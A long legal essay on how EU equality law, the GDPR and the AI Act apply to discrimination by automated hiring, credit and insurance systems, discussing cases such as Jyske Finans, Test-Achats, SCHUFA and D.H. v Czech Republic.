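Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his partner, who was born in Denmark, applied to the credit company Jyske Finans for a loan to buy a used car. Both gave their driving licences as proof of identity. The company asked only Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit, because his licence showed that he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It said it was following anti-money-laundering rules.

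In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination on the ground of ethnic origin. It reasoned that a person's ethnic group cannot be inferred from their country of birth, since no state has only one ethnic group. Ethnic origin depends on "a whole number of factors, some objective and others subjective". For indirect discrimination, the Court required a disadvantage to a particular ethnic group. The rule at issue applied to everyone born outside the EU, so it did not single out one group. This is a narrow reading, because a rule can disadvantage several minorities at once.

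A lender that enters country of birth into its model as one variable can cite this judgment, but the Court's reasoning is less helpful if the model combines country of birth with first name, preferred language and postcode. If ethnic origin consists of many factors, a model that combines many of them can approximate it much more closely than the Danish company did.

This judgment is hard to reconcile with *CHEZ*, where treating a district differently was enough to raise the question of direct discrimination. One difference is that the company CHEZ had talked about Roma, while Jyske Finans had applied a general rule. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) concludes that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination is contested and that the Court has not drawn it consistently.

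### Sex in insurance prices

Directive 2004/113 originally let states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used this exemption. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck the exemption down with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exemption without an end date worked against the directive's aim of equal premiums and was incompatible with the Charter.

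Nobody had to show that the insurers' statistics were wrong. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as an example of a protected ground that companies may not use even though it helps to predict claims. EU law therefore does not allow insurers to justify different prices for women and men with a true generalisation about either sex. The Strasbourg cases leave open whether such a generalisation can justify different treatment.

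An insurer therefore has to remove sex from its pricing model, but it can keep some variables that correlate with sex. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if more men drive such cars, because engine size itself affects the risk. It cannot base the price on the driver's height or weight, which would mostly be a way of guessing the driver's sex. The distinction is sensible but difficult to apply to a model with hundreds of variables. A variable such as part-time work might predict fewer claims because part-time workers drive less, or only because more of them are women.

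### Can a proxy be direct discrimination?

According to Parviainen, most academics think indirect discrimination is the most relevant category for software. But Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. If they are right, a company that uses a system with such a bias usually has no defence, however well the system predicts.

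They start from the premise that direct discrimination does not require intent. In 1990 the Court of Justice decided the case of Elisabeth Dekker, whom a Dutch training centre had considered the best candidate for a job. It turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination, regardless of the centre's financial reasons and even though all the other candidates were women. The premise is hard to dispute, and it removes the objection that software cannot discriminate directly because it has no intentions.

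The Dekker case also supports the view that using a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected ground amounts to using the ground itself. Pregnancy is linked to sex in this way, and marriage is linked to sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. Kelly-Lyth applies this reasoning to a system that scores a CV naming a girls' school lower than one naming a boys' school. Similarly, an experimental recruitment system at Amazon was trained on the records of a mostly male workforce and marked down CVs with signs that the applicant was a woman.

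The main difficulty is how close the link between the criterion and the protected characteristic has to be. British judges require exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free at its pool. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so the only people who had to pay because of the difference were men aged 60 to 64. The Court of Justice seems less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief can discriminate directly on the ground of religion, even though the ban could also affect someone wearing a large political badge. The Court has never said whether an overlap of 90% or 80% would be enough.

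Weerts and colleagues suggest that judges in effect ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. A woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, whereas a man can easily have a two-year gap in his CV. Even a strong statistical correlation between the criterion and the characteristic is not enough to meet this test.

They then looked for such links in a dataset from the 1994 US census that covers 48,842 people. One variable gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. Only one of the 19,716 husbands was recorded as female, and three of the 2,331 wives as male. But the variable as a whole scored 0.271 on a scale where 0 means that it reveals nothing about sex and 1 means that the two are interchangeable, because categories such as "own child" contain both men and women. A company that checks only the overall correlation could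 therefore miss that "husband" and "wife" are nearly perfect proxies for sex.

All 23 people from Laos in the dataset were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this link between country of origin and race, because the number is small and *Jyske Finans* is a precedent against it.

Two facts that seem harmless separately can also form a proxy together. The name of a school that used to admit only boys may reveal little about a graduate's sex by itself, but combined with a graduation date from before the school admitted girls, it shows that the graduate is a man. A model can find many such combinations, and it is uncertain how complicated a combination the courts would accept as a proxy.

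The exact correspondence test can also produce strange results. Parviainen mentions an audit of a CV screening system that favoured applicants who were called Jared or had played lacrosse at school. Almost everyone who gains from the preference for the name Jared is a man, but the preference disadvantages everyone else, including nearly all men, so it would not meet the British test. A rule that marked applicants down for attending a girls' school would meet it, although both rules favour men.

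The proxy must have significantly influenced the woman's own score, not just been available to the model. An expert can test this by changing the suspicious detail and running the system again, for instance by deleting "women's" from "captain of the women's chess club". The test works less well for writing style, which nobody can switch from female to male while leaving the rest of the CV unchanged. Some philosophers and social scientists object to all such comparisons, because sex and race shape a person's life too deeply for anyone to change them and hold everything else constant. Courts make these comparisons all the time, so the objection is unlikely to persuade a judge, but it shows why the results need careful interpretation. Language models make testing harder because the same CV can get different scores on different runs.

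When a manager subconsciously marks women down, British law treats this as direct discrimination, and the EU cases broadly support the same approach. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that if a model learns the manager's preferences from years of those decisions, it reproduces the same bias, and the employer should not get a defence merely because it has automated the decisions.

The argument is powerful in principle but would be hard to apply. Judges rely largely on intuition to decide whether a person was biased, and they have not developed a test that someone could run on a model. The same three authors, writing with Weerts in 2024, left this kind of case aside for that reason. The reason for a pattern can also be unclear. If slow speakers sell more, slow speech may be a sign of skill, or clients may prefer men, who may speak more slowly. And because most hiring records probably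 contain some bias, a broad version of the argument could reclassify much indirect discrimination as direct. An employer could then no longer defend a system by showing that it was fairer than the managers it replaced. The three authors could reply that the managers' bias was also unlawful and that the employer had no defence for it either.

Some systems work worse for certain groups. An Uber Eats courier in the United Kingdom challenged the company's facial recognition checks after they repeatedly locked him out, arguing that the software made more errors with people of colour. The case was settled with compensation in 2024, without a ruling on whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. Kelly-Lyth thinks it is artificial to deny that people in this position are disadvantaged because of race, but admits that existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover them.

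The rejected applicant's claim depends largely on what lowered her score. If her CV mentions maternity leave and the system deducts points for that, she has a strong claim of direct discrimination, because her case closely resembles Dekker's. If the system deducts points for any gap of two years, her claim is for indirect discrimination, and the employer can try to justify the rule. If the system learned to undervalue women from the decisions of biased managers, she can argue direct discrimination but should expect a dispute about the law as well as the facts. She would be wise to argue both direct and indirect discrimination in the same claim.

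### Loans to consumers

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) partly fills the gap in the table by banning loan conditions that discriminate on grounds including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. It also protects consumers who live legally in the EU from discrimination because of their nationality or place of residence. The national rules implementing the directive are due to apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

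Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them, which weakens the protection. This exception covers direct as well as indirect discrimination. A bank could try to defend an upper age limit with figures on repayment, whereas under *Test-Achats* an insurer cannot use figures to defend charging women more. The stricter equality directives still apply to sex and ethnic origin, alongside the credit rules.

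The directive also regulates how lenders assess whether a borrower can repay. They have to use relevant and accurate information about the borrower's finances. They may not use sensitive data such as information on health or religion, or take information from social networks. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a person at the lender to intervene. The consumer is then entitled to:

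- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and the risks of the automated processing;
- an opportunity to give their own point of view;
- a review of the assessment and of the decision on the loan.

A lender that refuses a loan must tell the consumer promptly. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also say so and explain how to contest it.

These rights would let the Muslim borrower who wants a loan for a new kitchen learn that software was involved and ask which factors counted against her. But the explanation concerns her own assessment. It need not reveal how the model scores Muslim applicants in general, and she would need to know that to show that her spending patterns acted as a proxy for religion. A bank employee who reviews her file and sees the same low score may also make the same decision.

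### Germany's choices

National parliaments can go further than the directives require, as Germany's has. Its General Equal Treatment Act (Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz), which has implemented the directives since 2006, also bans discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual identity in private insurance and in everyday contracts that companies normally conclude with anyone, such as cinema tickets. Germany already has much of what the 2008 proposal would require, but ILGA-Europe lists it among the states blocking the proposal. The Act still has gaps, since a loan whose terms depend on an individual credit check arguably does not count as an everyday contract under the Act.

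In 2026 the German government proposed reforming the Act to protect people more effectively and make their rights easier to enforce. Parliament gave the bill its first reading in June, and experts disagreed about it at the legal affairs committee's public hearing on 5 October (Bundestag, *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz*, 2026). In *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, von Stosch (2026) finds that the bill only partly achieves its aims.

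One proposed change would give people four months instead of two to claim compensation. Stein (2026), in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*, considers such changes too limited to solve the real problem of enforcement. Someone rejected by software may learn of the discrimination much later, so the date on which the period starts may matter more than its length. The Court of Justice accepted the two-month limit in a German case in 2010, provided that the period starts only when the applicant knows of the alleged discrimination.

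*Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises the bill mainly for not dealing with algorithmic discrimination at all. Its examples include recruitment systems that score women lower than men and a face check that locked a Black delivery driver out of his work account.

The government could answer that the Act already covers these cases, since its ban applies however an employer reaches a decision. The British government gave a similar answer in 2018, when it resisted a proposal for special rules on automated decisions at work. Kelly-Lyth largely agrees about the definitions. She thinks legislators should reinforce equality law instead of rewriting it, and that the greatest obstacle is that people cannot find out how the systems work. On that view, Lorch and Streitbörger are right that the bill leaves out something important, but better access to information would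 help victims more than a new definition of algorithmic discrimination.

Still, because the directives set only a minimum, the German parliament could usefully clarify some definitions. It could provide that an employer discriminates directly if its system has learned to copy biased decisions, or if its face recognition fails more often for Black workers. German claimants would then not have to wait for the Court of Justice to decide whether these cases are direct discrimination.

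## What data protection law and the AI Act add

The equality directives ban discriminatory results, so an employer breaks the law if its ranking system puts women at an unjustified disadvantage, even if the employer chose and tested the system carefully. Two EU regulations, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, instead set rules for how companies build and use automated systems. Both bind the woman's employer and the software firm directly.

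A company can break discrimination law while complying with rules on the design and supervision of automated systems, or the reverse. Xenidis describes a Finnish case in which a finance company refused a customer online credit because of a score based on data such as gender, language, age and place of residence. Finland's discrimination tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds and did not need rules on the design of scoring systems to do so. Conversely, an employer that assigns nobody to supervise its software could breach the AI Act even if the software ranks men and women fairly.

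### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person never objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
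- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data under the GDPR, so this stricter rule does not help the woman.

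She has a good case under the general rule. Nobody opened her CV before the system rejected her, and the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant decision. The employer could not easily rely on her consent, because consent must be freely given and an applicant who refuses can expect to lose her chance of the job.

The employer would do better to argue that it had to automate the selection to find someone to sign a contract with. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities accepted this argument for a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications. The woman's employer had several hundred. Its recruiters could read 400 CVs in 20 hours at three minutes each, so a court would probably expect them to.

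Article 22 is much easier for her to use than equality law, because she does not have to prove anything about how the system treats women. But she may gain little by winning. A recruiter who reads her CV may reject her again, and the employer can keep using a system that underrates women as long as a person makes the final decision.

### Is a score a decision?

In the woman's case, the employer both ran the software and rejected her. But lenders often buy their scores from a separate company, and each company can then say the other is responsible.

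This happened in *SCHUFA*, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms and said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

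The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also pointed out that if only the lender took a decision, as SCHUFA argued, the rules on automated decisions would not require the agency to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would not know how it had been calculated.

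The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, though it had serious doubts. The Court also did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. Lenders that refuse 99 of every 100 people with a low score obviously draw on it strongly enough, but it is unclear whether lenders that refuse 60 do.

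### A recruiter who glances at the ranking

Suppose the woman's employer adds a human step. The system ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the first 20 CVs and clicks a button to reject the other 380. The employer will say that a person made the decision.

Article 22 should still apply. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement has to be more than token, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The recruiter may have both but used neither for the 380. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed these cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

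The applicant could also rely on *SCHUFA* and argue that the ranking was itself the decision, since the recruiter drew strongly on it. The employer would reply that the Court was worried about a gap in protection when two companies are involved, and that no such gap exists here because the employer is responsible for both the ranking and the rejection. That distinction is fair, but the Court also gave "decision" a broad meaning that does not depend on the number of companies. The applicant would probably win on either argument.

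The case is harder if the recruiter spends half a minute on each CV with the score displayed at the top of the screen. The employer's records would be the best evidence. If its recruiters have regularly interviewed people from the lower half of the list, the score was one consideration among others, but if they have not done so in 50 vacancies, the score decided who got an interview. An employer cannot assume that its recruiters think independently just because it has told them to, since people tend to trust software too much. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI treaty lists this tendency among the sources of bias.

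Article 22 of the GDPR therefore gives women no claim if a recruiter reads every CV properly but still thinks a little less of each woman because the system gave her a lower score. They may well have a claim under equality law.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part on AI has become law, but the part on data protection has not. The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 of the GDPR from a right into a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions. It also wanted the contract exception to apply even where a person could have made the decision instead.

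Member states resisted the first idea. By March 2026, a draft in the Council appeared to have dropped it, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, the Council's presidency proposed keeping the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But it kept much of the second idea by moving it to the preamble, which would explain that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without full automation.

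The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that it had agreed its position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own. That may take a while, because members of the Parliament have proposed a very large number of changes, more than 1,000 of which the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* of who defends privacy. Until the two institutions agree, the original Article 22 applies.

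The April wording would weaken the woman's case. She could no longer win just by showing that recruiters had time to read 400 CVs. The employer would still have to show that automating the decision was necessary, but it is unclear what "necessary" would mean if an adequate alternative did not count against it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

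### Which systems are high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices, imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems and imposes few or no duties on most others. The bans already apply. One of them prohibits employers from using software that infers people's emotions at work. The Commission interprets this ban as covering job interviews too.

An annex to the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and the companies in the earlier examples would be in very different positions under that list.

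| What the system does | High-risk? | Must a private company assess the impact on fundamental rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks or filters job applications | Yes | Usually not |
| Targets job advertisements | Yes | Usually not |
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect financial fraud | Yes |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Sets prices for car or home insurance | No | No |
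| Screens tenants for a private landlord | Only if it assesses creditworthiness | Only if it assesses creditworthiness |

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems does not match the scope of the equality directives. The Muslim baker who wants a business loan has no claim for religious discrimination under the directives. But if he runs the bakery in his own name, the bank's model is high-risk because it assesses a natural person. A car insurer's postcode model is not high-risk, even though it may discriminate against Roma customers in breach of Directive 2000/43.

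The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely follows rules written by people. The hand-written rule that discards every CV with a gap of more than a year therefore falls outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR and equality law still apply to it, because neither is limited to AI.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) gives four situations in which this may be so: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them, or only prepares for an assessment.

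The provider makes this judgment itself, and Xenidis warns that providers could misuse the exemption to avoid the Act's requirements. But under the last subparagraph of Article 6(3), a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling, so the system that rejected the woman is high-risk, even though its provider might say that it only prepares the recruiter's decision. A tool that converts CVs into a uniform format or finds duplicates could qualify for the exemption.

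The provider of an exempt system must still document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. This was the right choice, because without a register nobody outside the company would know that it had exempted itself.

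### What the provider has to do

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the software firm must have a risk management system and keep it up to date for as long as the product is in use. The firm must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take suitable measures against them. For ranking software, a foreseeable misuse would be a recruiter rejecting everyone below the top 20 without reading their CVs. The firm must also test the software against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

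Article 10 of the AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If the firm trained its model on ten years of hiring decisions by mostly male managers, it would have to consider whether those decisions undervalued women.

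The Act does not specify how large a difference between men and women is too large. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards on risk management and bias. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Providers of recruitment, credit and insurance systems also check their own compliance, without an outside inspector. The Act's protection against discrimination therefore depends heavily on the standards, and on whether the authorities later check more than the provider's paperwork.

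### What the employer has to do

Article 26 applies to the employer as deployer. It must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- give the task of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may put fundamental rights at risk;
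- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

The last duty would have helped the woman most, because she only suspects that software ranked her. Her rights to an explanation are separate. The oversight duty overlaps with Article 22 of the GDPR, but it applies even when a person makes the final decision.

Article 26 of the AI Act does not expressly require the employer to compare the scores of men and women. The employer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so if the instructions do not mention this comparison, an employer could follow them for years without noticing that women rank lower. This is a serious weakness because a system's effect depends partly on who applies. A provider might test its product on CVs from the whole labour market, while one employer's applicants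 include many women returning from a career break.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Xenidis expects these assessments to make it easier for people and equality bodies to challenge discriminatory systems.

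The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use the high-risk credit and insurance systems in the table. If the woman had applied to a ministry that used the same product, the ministry would have had to do an assessment. A private employer normally does not, even though it can do an applicant the same harm. The exemption can be defended for small firms because it spares them paperwork, but it also covers a multinational that screens a million applicants a year.

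The GDPR still requires private employers to carry out a data protection impact assessment for systematic and extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions about people, which will usually include ranking job applicants. The assessment has to cover risks to people's rights and freedoms, so a careful employer would consider discrimination. But an employer that treats the assessment as a question of data security may overlook it.

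### What the 2026 amendments changed

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days before that, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems on the list, including those for recruitment, credit and insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

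The preamble to the amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to some countries not having set up their authorities. Companies understandably want standards before they have to comply, but the delay means that if the woman's rejection arrived today, neither the provider's duties under Articles 9 and 10 nor the employer's under Article 26 would yet apply. She would have to rely on the GDPR and equality law, which the amendment did not postpone.

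Some systems may stay exempt for much longer, because the duties do not apply to a system whose type and model is already on the market before the starting date, unless its design later changes significantly. The amending regulation clarifies that one lawful sale before that date is enough. A firm that sells its ranking product to one customer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same product to new customers in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030. Hiring models need regular retraining as jobs and CVs change, so providers will have a strong incentive to argue that retraining does not significantly change the design.

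The amendment also lets more companies use sensitive data to look for bias. Companies have difficulty finding out whether a system ranks an ethnic minority lower without knowing who belongs to it, but the GDPR generally forbids them to process such data. The original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends the exception to companies that deploy these systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council restored the condition that the processing be strictly necessary.

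The other conditions are also strict. A company may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must restrict and record access to the data, not share them with anyone else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. An employer might, for example, want to know whether its system disadvantages applicants of Turkish origin. It can test whether the system reacts to Turkish names by swapping the names on invented CVs, so it may not collect anyone's ethnic origin for that test. To find proxies such as schools or postcodes, it would probably need data about real applicants. The ban on sharing appears to stop it from sending those data to the provider, even though the provider may be the only one able to repair the model.

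Article 4a expressly does not require deployers to look for bias. An employer that finds bias also creates evidence against itself, so some will prefer not to look. The woman's employer has less of an excuse than most, because sex is not sensitive data under the GDPR and the employer never needed the special permission in Article 4a to compare men's and women's scores.

### Platform workers

EU law goes further for people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers systems that make or support decisions about these people, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having a human approve whatever the software suggests. Most of the rules protect self-employed people as well as employees.

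From the start of recruitment, platforms may not process data about a person's emotional state or private conversations, or use personal data to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, disability or trade union membership. At least every two years, they must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how their systems affect people, including whether the systems treat them equally. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. The AI Act places no comparable duty on ordinary employers.

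A human must also make any decision to suspend or close someone's account. This rule would help a courier who is repeatedly locked out by a face check, like the one who challenged Uber Eats in the United Kingdom. Workers can ask the platform to review significant decisions, and it must reply within two weeks. If a decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

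The member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Commission can now bring proceedings against any state that missed the deadline, but a courier there still cannot rely on the directive itself against a private platform. The courier could ask a judge to interpret existing labour law in line with the directive, or rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. Some national law was ahead of the directive. Since 2021, Spain has required companies of every kind to tell works councils about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

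The woman applied for an office job, so the directive does not cover her. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that the directive, the AI Act and the GDPR together still leave gaps for workers in conventional employment. They want the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. The Commission's executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. The Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate it.

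### A compliant system that discriminates

Suppose it is 2028 and all the duties in the AI Act apply. The provider of a system that ranks job applicants tests it on the CVs of 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 equally qualified men. Unknown to the provider, the system deducts ten points from any CV that mentions maternity leave, and 20 of the women mention it. These deductions lower the women's average score by 0.2 points. The provider decided in advance, with good reasons, to investigate any difference of more than one point between the two averages. It finds none and records the result. An employer then follows the provider's instructions, trains a recruiter to oversee the system and tells applicants that it is being used.

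Both companies may have complied fully with the Act, but each of the 20 women lost ten points because she had a child. If one of them loses an interview as a result, she has a strong claim of direct discrimination. The small difference between the averages is no defence, because equality law protects each applicant, not only women as a group. The employer's good faith is no defence either, as the Dutch training centre found when it turned down Elisabeth Dekker because she was pregnant.

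Article 10 requires the provider to examine properly for biases that lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures. A model can combine details in far more ways than anyone can test, so a competent provider can meet this requirement and will still miss some of them. An authority might nevertheless decide that this provider did not comply, because anyone testing recruitment software should think of maternity leave.

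A provider often cannot know whether its product will discriminate indirectly, because that depends on the job. A product might mark applicants down for two years away from work, which affects more women than men. An airline hiring pilots could probably justify this because recent flying experience matters for safety, but an employer hiring an office administrator would find it much harder. The provider assesses the product before selling it to both employers, while a court has to judge how each one used it.

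A provider that follows the technical standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but Xenidis points out that this presumption does not extend to anti-discrimination law. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, the authority can order the company responsible to remove the danger.

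## Proving discrimination by an opaque system

Anyone who sues normally has to prove their case. The woman who suspects the ranking system cannot do that alone, because the employer and the provider hold the scores, the other applicants' CVs and the model, while she has only a rejection email. European equality law therefore shifts the burden of proof to the other side once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. If the employer then cannot prove that it did not discriminate, she wins, even if nobody finds out exactly how the software scored her.

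### The two stages

Directive 2000/43, on ethnic origin, requires the claimant to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that someone has discriminated. The directive on sex discrimination at work uses almost the same words. The claimant has to prove those facts in the ordinary way. If a woman says that an employer's system passed 30% of men and 18% of women, she must show that the figures are right, but she does not have to prove that sex caused the difference. The employer then has to explain the difference, for example by showing that the men were better qualified. If the discrimination is indirect, the employer can also try to justify the rule that put women at a disadvantage.

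The Strasbourg Court starts from a stricter standard of proof but reaches a similar result. According to its guide to Article 14, applicants normally have to prove their allegations beyond reasonable doubt, but the Court accepts any kind of evidence and may draw inferences from it. Once an applicant has shown a difference in treatment, the government has to justify it, much as employers had to in the cases about dismissed trade unionists.

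National judges who ignore the second stage can put their country in breach of Article 14. In *Bakradze v. Georgia*, the former judge produced enough evidence to suggest that the authorities had passed her over because of her role in an NGO and her criticism of the judiciary. The Strasbourg Court found a violation because the Georgian courts never required the High Council of Justice to prove otherwise. If the woman produced solid figures and a national court insisted that she explain how the model works, her lawyer could cite this judgment, although it concerned a public body and the freedoms of expression and association.

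### School placements in Ostrava

In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about biased school tests, eighteen Roma children had to prove discrimination from its effects because nothing in Czech law mentioned Roma.

They relied on a questionnaire sent in 1999 to the head teachers of 8 special schools and 69 primary schools in the town of Ostrava. The special schools had 1,360 pupils, of whom 762, or 56%, were Roma. In the primary schools, Roma made up 2.26% of the 33,372 pupils. Overall, 50.3% of the town's Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of the others, so a Roma child was about 27 times as likely to be in one.

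The Czech government objected that the figures only reflected the head teachers' opinions, since there were no official records of pupils' ethnic origin. The Grand Chamber accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable. But the figures showed a clear trend, which the government's own reports and several independent bodies confirmed, and the government had offered no alternative figures. The Court held that statistics are enough to shift the burden of proof if they "appear on critical examination to be reliable and significant", and that applicants can also prove indirect discrimination without statistics.

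The government then had to show that the difference came from objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin. It pointed to the test results, but the Court saw a danger that the tests were biased. It also argued that the parents had consented, but they had signed a pre-completed form that did not mention the alternatives, and the Court held that in any case nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination. An employer probably could not justify a similar difference by showing that applicants had ticked a box to accept automated screening.

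The Court did not examine the eighteen children's individual cases. It reasoned that because the practice harmed Roma pupils as a group, the applicants "necessarily suffered the same discriminatory treatment". This inference is generous, since some of them might have gone to a special school even under a fair test.

Four of the seventeen judges dissented, including Judge Zupančič, who complained that the Czech Republic would have avoided the ruling if it had treated the problem with "benign neglect". Employers that check their systems for bias could make a similar complaint. But having no figures is also risky, because the Czech government had none with which to rebut the results of the applicants' questionnaire.

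Few hiring systems will show a gap as wide as the one in Ostrava. In *Oršuš*, a Croatian case, the Strasbourg Court found that the statistics alone did not raise a presumption of discrimination. It relied instead on the fact that schools had put only Roma pupils in separate classes for poor language skills.

### Averages, public statements and refusals

The EU rule owes much to a case about a pay system that employees could not understand. The Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for things such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew their total pay but not how the company calculated it. Their union sued, showing that men in two grades earned more on average than women, but lost in 1985 because the figures covered too few people. It tried again with figures for 157 employees between 1982 and 1986, which showed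 that men earned 6.85% more on average.

In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that an employer has to prove that its pay system does not discriminate if the system completely lacks transparency and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. The women could find out only average pay, so without this rule they could not have enforced their right to equal pay. To prove that the system did not discriminate, the employer would have to show how it had applied its criteria, which would force it to make the system transparent.

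Danfoss had treated flexibility partly as a general assessment of how well its employees worked. The Court thought it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so if such a criterion consistently disadvantaged women, the employer must have misapplied it and could not justify it. A claimant could make the same argument about a score for overall "fit" that ranks women lower across hundreds of vacancies. The employer would have a better answer than Danfoss did, because applicants' qualifications can differ more than those of people who already do the same job.

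The lack of transparency did not shift the burden of proof by itself; the union also had to produce average pay figures. Rejected job applicants would find similar evidence harder to gather because they rarely know one another, whereas a union can collect its members' payslips.

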